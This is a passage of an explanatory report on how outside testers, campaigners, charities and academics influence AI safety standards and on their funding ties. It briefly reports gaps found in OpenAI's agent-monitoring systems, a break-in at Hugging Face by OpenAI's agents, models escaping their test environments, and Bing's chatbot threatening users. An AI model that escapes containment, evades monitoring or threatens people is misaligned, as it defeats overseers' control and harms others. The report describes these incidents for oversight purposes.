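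A 2026 test of OpenAI's internal monitoring is more clearly connected to a change in practice. OpenAI uses automated systems to watch the AI agents that work inside the company. A researcher from METR and another from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, examined these systems for three weeks with unusually deep access. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) reported that the monitoring had gaps and did not cover some training when the test began. OpenAI has since extended monitoring to all training of this kind for its most capable models. It may have already planned some of this, but the testers had identified the same gap.

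That work differed from most outside testing because it examined the company's safety systems, not only the model. A model can pass every test while the company fails to notice what its agents are doing. To find such problems, testers need to see how staff work, which is one reason Amodei has called for evaluators who work inside a developer with access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this in the autumn of 2026 and says such evaluators have started. The arrangement is voluntary, and no law would stop the company from asking them to leave.

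More developers will soon need outside testers. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the White House's AI task force and the companies that signed its September accord have agreed that each company should partner with a third-party evaluator by 31 December 2026. Nobody knows what will happen to a company that misses the deadline. Higher demand could help testers insist on better terms, because few organisations can do the work, but it could also lead developers to hire the testers who scrutinise them least.

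### Grades for companies

Non-profits without access to models can still compare what developers publish. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies for its AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, the institute's staff collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Existential safety here means having a credible plan to keep control of AI much more capable than people.

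The experts gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ overall and Google DeepMind a C. Five other companies, including xAI, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, received grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for existential safety. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, and those that answered gave the experts more information.

Google DeepMind objected that its safety work went well beyond what an earlier edition of the index captured. The complaint is fair and applies equally to the study of the White House commitments, which also relied on company disclosures.

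The grades also depend on the graders' judgement and on which areas the institute chose to grade. The institute is not neutral, as it has campaigned for a pause in AI development and for a ban on superintelligence. A company that thinks such a ban is a mistake will not accept "existential safety" as a fair area to grade. Publishing the evidence behind each grade lets critics check it, but doesn't settle which areas should be graded.

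There is little evidence that the grades have changed what companies do, but they give journalists and job applicants a quick comparison that no government provides. Amodei writes that Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them, and that those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He has a motive to believe this because it supports his company's strategy, but if he is right, a developer with a bad grade could lose some of its best applicants.

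### Open statements

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman, Amodei and Hassabis. The statement contained no specific commitments, so developers could sign it without changing their practices.

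The statement changed what people in power were willing to say. In her annual speech to the European Parliament that September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read it out and called for an international panel on AI's risks. That is good evidence that the statement helped to set the agenda, but there is no such evidence that it changed a safety standard. Two months before the statement, the Future of Life Institute had made a specific demand in an open letter, asking developers to pause the training of models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More people signed the letter than the statement, but no leading developer announced a pause.

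The Center for AI Safety took a more confrontational approach in November 2026, when it organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it, The Next Web reported. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster. Within a week, the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

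Anthropic announced its pause on general releases 12 days after the statement. The timing suggests that the statement may have influenced the decision, but Amodei had already called for slower development earlier that autumn, and the company had other reasons to be cautious. The criticism also seems to conflict with the safety index, where Anthropic shared the top grade, though both could be right, since the best company in a group may still not be good enough.

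### The Dumfries House Principles

Charities can also bring companies together to agree on a text. King Charles III invited AI leaders to Dumfries House, his estate in Scotland, in September 2026. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity that runs private discussions on international affairs, organised the meeting and then developed a set of principles in confidential talks with the participants (Constantin, 2026, *King Charles's AI summit produces 10 principles for human-centred AI*). The foundation published the principles at Buckingham Palace on 4 December.

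The ten principles include "prudence at the frontier", fair sharing of AI's benefits and burdens, and human accountability where the stakes are highest. Most are hard to disagree with. Thesis9's *Are the King's 'Machina Carta' AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that the practical advice under each is more specific. For example, when AI plays a part in a grave decision about someone's health, schooling, security or treatment by the courts, that person should be able to appeal to a human. A regulator could base a standard on that, but someone would first have to decide which decisions count as grave and how quickly a human must respond to an appeal.

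Accounts differ on whether the companies signed the principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, calls Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft signatories. But Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026) describes people from these companies only as contributors, and Faisal (2026), in *King Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI*, reports that the text has no list of signatories. The difference matters if critics later want to hold a company to the principles. George Osborne of OpenAI publicly welcomed them, which is a weaker commitment than a signature.

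The drafting was less open than at Asilomar in 2017, where the organisers at least published how participants voted and what level of support a principle needed. The King said there had been robust debate and some disagreement over the new principles, but the talks were confidential, so the public can't tell who objected to what. People from universities and civil society also contributed, but nobody outside the talks can check whether they strengthened the text or only lent it credibility.

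Confidentiality may have been necessary to get rival companies to attend. Andrew Rogoyski of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred AI told the Associated Press that Britain could bring them together partly because of the palace's prestige and partly because it was not competing with the United States and China for leadership in AI (ABC News, *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026). A campaign group that had just called one of the companies unsafe would have found it harder to bring them together.

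The principles are too recent to have had any effect on the companies. They carry no penalties, and no organisation is responsible for checking whether anyone follows them. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who heads the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, approved of the principles. But companies, he told the BBC, could not go on acting as if they alone decided what happens. Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, hopes governments will agree on a global AI deal at the G20 summit in November 2027. Some of its language could come from the principles, as the language for California's law came from the responsible scaling policy.

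### Disagreements among non-profits

Civil society groups disagree about what governments should prioritize in AI policy, although companies and governments often speak of them as if they had one view. At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, a group of civil society attendees, including the AI Now Institute, issued a communiqué calling for regulation and urging governments to deal with the harm AI was already doing. Five months earlier, the Center for AI Safety had asked governments to make preventing human extinction from AI a priority.

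The disagreement affects what the law covers. ARC Evals was interested in catastrophes, so its proposal dealt with biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and the frameworks companies wrote afterwards followed it. California's SB 53 in turn defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A hiring tool that rejected thousands of disabled applicants would not meet that definition. If a civil rights group had written the first influential framework, the law might have covered quite different harms.

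These priorities can coexist. Economic Security California Action backed SB 53 although the bill mainly concerned catastrophe, and its whistleblower protections could be a model for addressing other harms. Groups on both sides also tend to distrust voluntary promises. They compete more for the attention of politicians and donors than they disagree over what a good rule would contain.

People who worry about catastrophe also disagree with each other, and in 2023 they argued on the forum LessWrong about whether to support responsible scaling policies at all. *Responsible Scaling Policies* (elifland, 2023) collects the posts. In their post titles, Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, called the policies "pauses done right", while Siméon Campos, who later helped to score companies' frameworks against practice in other industries, called them "risk management done wrong".

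Some critics feared that politicians would treat a company's policy as a reason not to legislate. METR revised its page in October 2023, a month after publishing it, to say that it did not see the policies as a substitute for regulation. It also acknowledged that its staff held different views on pausing AI. The critics had a point, since California ended up enforcing the companies' own frameworks. But Governor Newsom had vetoed the stricter alternative, so it is not clear that a less compromising campaign would have achieved more.

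Testers and campaigners also need different relationships with companies. METR can find a gap in OpenAI's monitoring only if OpenAI gives it access, so it has the same reason to be tactful as the government institutes. The Center for AI Safety can call Anthropic unsafe because its statement didn't depend on access to Anthropic's models. A field with only testers might become too tactful, but campaigners alone would know too little about what happens inside the companies.

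### OpenAI's subpoenas

Campaigning against a large company carries risks. In 2025 OpenAI was defending a lawsuit by Elon Musk over its plan to move from non-profit control to a more conventional corporate structure. As part of the case, it sent subpoenas (legal demands for documents or testimony) to non-profits that had criticised it. NBC News counted at least seven such non-profits that October.

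One of them was Encode, whose general counsel, Nathan Calvin, said that a sheriff's deputy came to his home one evening in August with subpoenas for Encode and for him personally. According to Calvin, OpenAI wanted his private messages about SB 53, including those with legislators, while the legislature was still considering the bill. He said that Musk did not fund Encode, and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

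Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that OpenAI had tried to punish anyone for supporting SB 53. He said Encode's brief supporting Musk's side in the case raised reasonable questions about who was funding Encode and whether Musk was coordinating OpenAI's critics. He described subpoenas as a normal part of a lawsuit.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask about Musk, because he runs a competing company and a rival could secretly use a non-profit to attack a competitor. This concern explains the questions about Encode's funding much better than it explains the request for messages about a state bill. Even Joshua Achiam, who then led OpenAI's work on its mission, said publicly that the episode didn't look good.

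As with the FTC inquiry that covers METR, answering such demands can be a heavy burden for a small organisation, whatever the motive behind them. Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, said that insurers refused to cover the group after it received a subpoena. The demands did not stop SB 53, which Newsom signed the month after the deputy's visit to Calvin.

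## How academics supply evidence and draft rules

Academics influence AI standards mainly by giving governments evidence, and occasionally a government asks them to write the rules. They seldom campaign against companies, and most have never tested an unreleased model. In the United States, the easiest way to give evidence is to submit a public comment. Anyone can submit one, and a federal agency must consider the comments on a proposed rule before finalizing it.

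### What commenters cite

*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues at the University of Washington, examines 40 American requests for public comment on AI that each led to a government response, such as a report or guidance. The requests drew 13,698 comments. The researchers kept 2,664 after removing copies from mass campaigns, some unusable files, and comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals. They used AI models to extract the citations and help sort them, and adjusted for length when comparing groups of commenters, because longer comments cite more.

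| Commenter | Citations relative to business | Citations in a comment of typical length | Research articles relative to business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Universities | 2.40 times | 9.6 | 8.16 times |
| Civil society | 2.32 times | 9.3 | 3.39 times |
| Government bodies | 2.15 times | 8.6 | 5.57 times |
| Trade groups and coalitions | 1.67 times | 6.7 | 1.13 times |
| Businesses | 1 | 4.0 | 1 |
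| Individuals | 0.62 times | 2.5 | 0.61 times |

Universities led businesses most in citing research articles, which they did at about eight times the business rate (7.84 in the paper's text, 8.16 in its chart). Businesses mostly cited websites, which could range from technical reports to company blogs. Trade groups, which often represent the same businesses, cited laws and court cases more than three times as often, so companies may leave legal arguments to their associations. The differences in total citations among the top four groups were too small to be statistically reliable. The AI extraction also made mistakes, but they would have to be spread very unevenly between universities and businesses to explain the gap of more than two to one.

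These results count against one theory of regulatory capture, in which companies send an agency so much technical material that only the companies can make sense of it. Tran and colleagues found little sign of this in the comments.

They also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. More than half of the 779 commenters in this analysis did so at least once, but 38 of them accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 included 13 civil society groups, 10 businesses, nine universities and six trade groups. When citing research, universities cited themselves most, at 40%, compared with about 16% for businesses and 14% for civil society. They write in the discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research, but the paper's figures contradict this. A high rate is less suspicious for a university, since universities produce much of the research on any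 subject.

Preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review, made up 42% of the research citations. The groups did not differ reliably in how much they cited preprints. But when businesses cited their own research, 64% of it was in preprints, compared with 38% for universities. The business figure is based on only 117 citations.

### Honest brokers and issue advocates

The paper's title comes from the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr., who described several roles for experts in *The Honest Broker* (2007). An issue advocate uses evidence to argue for a particular policy and so narrows the choice. An honest broker sets out a range of policies, with the evidence on each, and lets politicians choose. A science arbiter answers factual questions without discussing what to do.

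Suppose an agency is considering rules for software that sorts job applications. An issue advocate might send the agency every study that supports mandatory audits. An honest broker would compare audits with public disclosure, lawsuits and no new rule. A science arbiter would report how often the software wrongly rejects disabled applicants. All three roles are useful, and open advocacy does no harm. Pielke worried more about experts who argue for a policy while claiming only to report the science.

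Tran and colleagues conclude that businesses act as issue advocates, while civil society groups act as honest brokers because they cited every type of source more often than businesses did. Universities come closer to science arbiters. But the data don't record which policies a comment supported, so they can't show whether it widened or narrowed the choice of policies. A campaign group can cite laws, news and research to support a single demand. The paper also describes civil society groups as "drawing on whatever sources support their position", which sounds more like advocacy.

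Citations are also a poor measure of influence. Many of the 40 requests never led to a regulation, so the researchers had no final rule to compare with the comments. In other fields, Susan Webb Yackee and colleagues found that businesses had disproportionate influence on final rules. Alexander Love examined 854 federal rules and found that about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often mention a comment to reject it, which helps them defend the rule in court.

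A company may not need citations to persuade officials. If it is the only organisation that has tested a model, a brief mention of an unpublished result could matter more to an official than many citations of papers on older models. The company can also make its case in meetings, which professors are less likely to attend.

### How independent experts wrote the EU code

The EU gave academics a more direct role in its code of practice for general-purpose models. Its AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the rules for these models, appointed independent experts to chair four working groups. The chairs and vice-chairs wrote every draft, starting with the one in the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024). Companies could only ask them for changes, whereas a company on a European standards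 committee can offer its own policy as the first text.

According to the European Commission, nearly 1,000 people from companies, universities, civil society and governments attended the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, and the AI Office had already received almost 430 written submissions. Second and third drafts followed in December 2024 and March 2025, and the final code appeared on 10 July 2025, about two months late.

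Participants had limited opportunity to comment. MediaLaws' *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet* describes how members of the groups could answer online polls, submit questions, fill in a questionnaire or ask to speak. Only ten preselected people could speak at each meeting. Each of the four groups was due to meet three times, which would allow 120 speaking slots for almost 1,000 participants. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) set a deadline of 30 March for written comments, which gave participants less than three weeks.

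Developers of general-purpose models had extra access because the AI Office invited them to separate workshops with the chairs. According to the European Commission, nobody could reveal who had said what, but the office promised to give all participants summary minutes. After heavy criticism of the third draft, the process paused while officials consulted the developers again.

Talking to developers separately made sense because they know which tests are practical, and a code that none of them signed would be of little use. But the need for their signatures also gave them leverage that other participants lacked. Developers could threaten not to sign, while a civil rights group could withhold only its approval. The threat had limits because a developer that doesn't sign must still follow the law and, since August 2026, can be fined for breaking it.

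Some provisions became weaker between drafts. The first draft included large-scale discrimination in its list of systemic risks, meaning risks serious enough to affect the whole EU market. The final code's list of risks that every signatory with a sufficiently powerful model must assess has only four entries:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
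- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation

Developers must still consider whether a model poses other risks, including to fundamental rights, but they have more freedom to decide it doesn't. Groups concerned mainly with discrimination therefore lost more than groups concerned with catastrophe.

The final code kept the requirement for independent evaluation of the most powerful models. It makes exceptions if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if the developer looks for a qualified evaluator and can't find one. The second exception could apply often at first, but may become rarer as more testers enter the field.

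Both sides complained. Corporate Europe Observatory argued in April 2025 that the separate workshops had given large technology companies privileged access. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) concludes that industry participation significantly shaped the code, and cites an article by Paul Nemitz and Amin Oueslati on how American firms were weakening it. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Complaints from opposite directions suggest that neither side simply dictated the text, though they don't prove that the experts struck the right balance.

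The AI Office must review the code at least every two years, so the first review is due by July 2027. Companies will know by then which parts cost them most, but civil society groups will find it harder to tell which parts worked unless they can see what the companies report.

### A panel that can raise the alarm

Academics also help enforce the AI Act. In June 2026 the European Commission appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts, most of whom work at universities (*AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). Members serve for two years, publish declarations of interests and may not have conflicts of interest involving AI developers.

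The panel's main power is the qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a concrete risk across the EU or is powerful enough to need stricter rules. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that an alert must give reasons and needs a simple majority, which would be 31 votes if all 60 members took part. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model and ask the developer to act. The panel can't demand documents itself. If a third of its members (20 people) agree, it can ask the Commission to request them, but the AI Office may refuse.

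There was no public sign by the end of November 2026 that the panel had issued an alert. After a special meeting on 9 October about models escaping human control, members took the less formal step of contributing questions that the AI Office sent to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The questions covered every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since.

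An alert might have added little there, because the incidents were already public and the AI Office could investigate without one. Alerts would have been more valuable a year earlier. *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models' enforcement gap* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission planned to rely on them from August 2025 until it gained its full powers in August 2026. But it did not appoint the panel until June 2026, so nobody could issue alerts for ten of those twelve months.

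Good questions also help only if someone can check the answers. In November 2026, three non-profits, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, including Stuart Russell, told EU leaders in a letter that the EU AI Act's most demanding duties rest on what developers declare about themselves. They wanted the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results (summarised in Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

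### Reports that recommend nothing

The International AI Safety Report began at the 2023 Bletchley summit, where governments asked for a shared account of the science. Yoshua Bengio chairs it. About 100 experts contribute to each full edition, and a panel nominated by around 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD comments on the drafts. The British government provides the secretariat, but the independent experts have the final say over the content. At the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, governments instead approve the summary for policymakers line by line. That approval may make the text harder for governments to disown, but the process also lets them weaken it.

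The International AI Safety Report describes risks, possible safeguards, and the strength of the evidence for each, but it doesn't recommend policies. In Pielke's terms, its writers are closer to science arbiters than to advocates. This restraint helps governments that disagree about regulation to support the same document, but it also means ministers can't learn from the report whether its writers think a law is necessary.

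A report that makes no recommendations still involves value judgements, because its writers decide which risks to cover. The second full edition, published in February 2026, concentrated on emerging risks from the most capable systems. Readers more concerned about today's hiring software would find less in it, even if every sentence was accurate.

The UN has since set up a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 experts from all regions. Its first brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, appeared on 21 September 2026, within months of the incident. The panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the findings. The panel concluded that stopping this incident did not guarantee that people could reliably control AI agents. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat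 the uncertainty as evidence that the systems would stay controllable.

Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, sits on the EU's 60-member scientific panel, and chaired one of the working groups that wrote the EU code. He is an obvious choice for each post. Having the same people on several bodies can prevent needless contradictions, but it also means that governments that consult all four get less independent advice than it seems.

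### How much evidence a rule needs

Academics disagree about how strong the evidence should be before a government acts. In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before adopting "highly committal" policies to address it. They asked for research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do without it. If a model's advice on making a poison is no better than a library book's, restricting the model would burden its developers and users without making anyone much safer. A mistaken rule can also be hard to repeal, especially once established companies have adapted to it and see that it keeps competitors out.

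Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that a high bar for evidence can prevent the evidence from appearing. Companies hold much of the relevant data and choose what to release. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the causes. Some harms, such as subtle bias, are hard to measure, and a disaster that has never happened leaves no data. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, flew nine successful missions before it exploded on its tenth.

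Companies may even have a reason not to investigate the dangers of their AI systems. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice that warns businesses against writing down dangers, because an opposing lawyer could later use the documents in court. Without a duty to record risks, a company that investigates thoroughly may be worse off than one that doesn't. A government that waits for proof of danger before acting then rewards companies for not producing that proof.

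Casper and colleagues propose treating two types of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, such as by banning the release of certain models. Process regulation governs how they do it, such as by requiring them to register models, assess risks or report incidents. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a reason to delay a ban, but they think it is a reason to adopt process regulation sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 such measures, from government testing institutes to protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they found that the EU had adopted most of them at least in part, while the United States had fully adopted only the first, a government testing institute.

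Casper and colleagues also compare today's demands for evidence with those of the tobacco industry, which used doubt to delay regulation for years. The comparison is a fair warning about motives, but it is little help in judging who is right. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer long before governments acted on it, whereas the evidence on the worst AI risks is still thin and disputed, so someone can sincerely want more of it. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that supporters of a high standard of evidence vary, but they criticise Bommasani's article for leaving out five authors' company ties.

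Their claim that process rules do little harm is plausible for a company the size of Google but weaker for a small developer. Reports are also useful only if someone reads them. A government that collected thousands of pages from developers but had only a dozen people to study them would gain little, and the companies might cite the paperwork as proof of oversight.

### What companies disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index gives some idea of how much evidence companies hold back. Researchers at Stanford and other universities, including Bommasani, score developers on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models, from the sources of training data to the effects on users.

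| Edition | Average score out of 100 |
| --- | --- |
| October 2023 | 37 |
| May 2024 | 58 |
| December 2025 | 40 |

In the December 2025 edition, IBM scored highest of the 13 companies, with 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, and the French developer Mistral's fell from 55 to 18. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, how people used their models, and what effects the models had.

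The average may have fallen partly because the researchers revised the indicators and added first-time participants, several of which scored badly. The scores also measure openness, not safety, so a company could get full marks for honestly describing a dangerous model. But the low scores for use and effects support Casper's argument, because regulators would need information about both to tell whether a model was harming anyone.

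The rise in 2024 shows that academics can get companies to disclose more by asking. For that edition, the researchers invited companies to submit reports, and several disclosed information they had not published before. The later results suggest that a company can stop disclosing when it no longer sees a benefit.

### The California expert report

The dispute over evidence had practical consequences in California. When Governor Newsom vetoed the stricter AI bill in 2024, he said that regulation must rest on "empirical evidence and science". He then sought advice from a group of experts led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who ran the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. Li had publicly opposed the vetoed bill and was one of Bommasani's co-authors.

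The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025 after taking comments on a draft. It said that evidence should include forecasts and lessons from other industries as well as observed harm. Like Casper and colleagues, the group drew on the history of tobacco and fossil fuels. It recommended more disclosure by developers, third-party assessments, a system for reporting incidents, and protection for whistleblowers and for outside researchers who test models in good faith.

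The group took no position on any particular bill, but lawmakers were already working on one. SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later, includes disclosure, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, and his office said it built on the report. The law doesn't require outside assessments or protect outside researchers, so it omits the parts of the report that would have let outsiders check developers' results.

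It is hard to say how much the report changed. Senator Wiener had introduced the bill before the final report came out, and non-profits had campaigned for similar measures. The report probably helped Newsom most, because he could point to experts he had chosen when he signed an AI safety bill exactly a year after his veto.

By then the two academic camps were close to agreement. Bommasani, the three leaders of the California group and others wrote in *Science* in 2025 that policy should rest on evidence and also help produce it faster, which is nearly what Casper and colleagues had proposed. The two camps would still disagree about when to forbid something, but that disagreement no longer needs to delay reporting rules.

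### What universities can't do

Academics often have to work with old models and little computing power. Companies produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and universities produced 15, according to *How the global community can come together to understand AI's risks*, a late 2024 article on the OECD's AI policy site. According to the same article, the share of new AI PhDs who stayed in academia fell from 42% in 2011 to under 20% in 2022, while more than 70% went to industry, so the people best able to check AI companies' work are likely to be employed by those companies.

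Universities can examine the inner workings of models whose weights are public, in ways that a company might not allow with its own models. But a safeguard that fails in one of these models may work in a stronger private one, or the reverse. Academics who test a private model through its public website can't see how the developer trained it, and they risk losing their accounts if the company decides that the tests break its terms of use.

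Peer review is also slow. A paper that takes a year to appear may describe a model that its developer has already withdrawn. This is one reason commenters rely so heavily on preprints. In the study by Tran and colleagues, 43% of the preprints had later passed peer review, and some of the others may not have had time to. The UN panel avoided the delay by publishing its brief in an "advance unedited version", though it was assessing a known incident and did not have to run a long experiment. Long experiments can fall behind the models even with a developer's full cooperation, as Anthropic's inconclusive laboratory trial on biological weapons shows.

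International bodies take even longer. Scientists met in Austria in 1980 and 1985 to discuss climate change, governments set up the IPCC in 1988, and it published its first report two years later. The OECD article therefore backed a proposal to divide the work, with the UN building agreement among governments while a smaller group published faster reports on extreme risks. The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report now roughly follow that plan, although the UN's first brief was the quicker response to this summer's break-in.

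The EU's AI Act partly addresses academics' lack of access to AI models. The Commission can appoint members of the scientific panel to evaluate a model on its behalf, which would let a university researcher examine a system that the developer would otherwise keep closed. The developer could be fined for refusing access. The researcher could not disclose confidential information, so colleagues could not fully check the work.

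## Who pays non-profits and academics, and how their independence can be protected

The European Commission bars members of its scientific panel from having conflicts of interest involving AI developers. Such a rule would be hard to apply across the field, because AI companies pay for a lot of university research, hire people from non-profits, and decide which testers may see an unreleased model. Non-profits and academics may therefore have reasons to please a company even if they earn nothing from selling AI.

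### Four kinds of dependence

An outsider can depend on AI companies for money, future jobs or access to models. Shared beliefs can also compromise an outsider's judgement, even if they receive nothing from a company. People who studied together, socialise together and agree about which dangers matter most may trust each other's work too readily. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) argues that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain.

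METR, the non-profit tester, depends on AI companies mostly for access. It has said that they do not pay for its evaluations, although some have given it free use of models and computing credits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the kind of conditions that can come with access. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to leave out details that could help other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had made cuts, and say whether a finding depended on the missing evidence. Readers therefore know that important evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's account of what it means.

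METR also says that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees (quoted in Gyges, 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). METR deserves credit for disclosing these ties, but Gyges argues that accountants with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

The Partnership on AI relies more on money from its member companies. It doesn't need access to unreleased models, but it would have little purpose if those companies stopped taking part.

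The Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre, got most of its money from governments and about a third from industry, according to *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020). Its faculty had included a Google vice-president and the heads of AI at Uber and Nvidia. Abdalla and Abdalla thought the institute had been largely quiet about ethical problems at the companies that funded it, but acknowledged that the funding might not be the reason.

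| | METR | Partnership on AI | Vector Institute, as of 2020 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Type | Tester | Forum for companies and non-profits | Academic research centre |
| Money | Donations, plus free model use and computing credits from companies | Company grants and dues, foundations | Mostly governments, about a third from industry |
| Jobs | Its founder used to work at OpenAI | Company employees sit on its board | Some faculty also held senior company posts |
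| Access | Needs unreleased models and internal documents | Needs companies to attend | Can do much of its work on public models |
| Belief | Staff have friends at AI companies | Assumes that working with companies is useful | Critics say it treats fairness as a mathematical problem |

A ban on company money would transform the Partnership on AI, but METR depends on companies mainly for access, which the ban would not change. A legal right of access would help METR more, though it would not help the Partnership.

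The hope of a future job is the hardest of these ties to see, because nobody may have offered the job yet. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traced careers within the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that evaluate AI. The chief executive of one member, Guidelight, had been OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser and later ran a philanthropic fund's AI programme. A METR board member had been a founding adviser to another member, Transluce. These careers don't show that anyone softened a finding, and people who have worked at an AI company often make better testers. But if most evaluators come from the same professional circle, they may make the same mistakes.

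### Company money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla's *Grey Hoodie Project* examines how many computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley had received money from 14 large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It covers 267 professors, but its percentages exclude the many who did not publish enough about their funding to be classified.

| Professors | Had received research money or awards from these companies | Had any financial tie, including student funding and past jobs |
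| --- | --- | --- |
| All computer science | 77 of 149 (52%) | 125 of 148 (84%) |
| Published on AI ethics or fairness | 19 of 33 (58%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

The 52% could be as low as 29% or as high as 73%, depending on how many of the 118 professors with unknown funding had received company money. The 84% includes people whose only tie was an internship years earlier. All four universities are elite and attract more industry money than most.

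Abdalla and Abdalla compared technology companies with the tobacco industry, which set up a research council in 1954 as evidence mounted that smoking caused lung cancer. The council paid for some good science, but its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They preferred basic cancer research and studies that attributed cancer to something else, such as keeping pet birds. The industry could influence the evidence by choosing what to fund, without falsifying any of it.

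The comparison has limits, several of which Abdalla and Abdalla admit. Most people think technology companies have done more good than harm, and AI's harms are harder to trace than deaths from smoking. Lawsuits eventually exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but Abdalla and Abdalla had no similar evidence about technology companies, so they did not claim that these companies set out to manipulate academics. They chose the comparison with tobacco partly to provoke a "negative gut reaction", which is a questionable way to persuade people who doubt that the two industries are alike. When early readers objected that peer review would catch any bias, Abdalla and Abdalla replied that it had not solved the problem in medical research.

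Newer research suggests that direct company funding is less common than the 2020 figures might imply. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Companies had funded about 10% of the papers from 2018 to 2022, while public bodies and non-profits had funded 51%. The two sets of results are compatible because Abdalla and Abdalla counted professors who had ever received company money, whereas the 2025 study counted a paper as company-funded only if its acknowledgements named a company as a funder. The 10% figure is also a minimum, because some authors leave funders out.

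Company-funded papers had a disproportionate influence. Gnewuch and Ruas found that 12% of them were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with no funding. This may be because companies picked the best researchers or gave them better equipment. The share of papers with company funding had fallen to 9% by 2022, when the data end, so the study doesn't cover the investment boom that followed ChatGPT.

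Companies also influence the field by doing much of the research themselves. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research in a year when Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. It adds that companies' safety research concentrates on alignment and testing before release, and gives less attention to problems such as bias after release. A standards committee may therefore find much more evidence on whether a model follows instructions than on whom it harms.

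### Foundations that own AI shares

Non-profits that refuse company money often rely on foundations, but some of those foundations own shares in AI companies. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is one of the largest funders of AI safety work. Its main donors are Cari Tuna and her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic.

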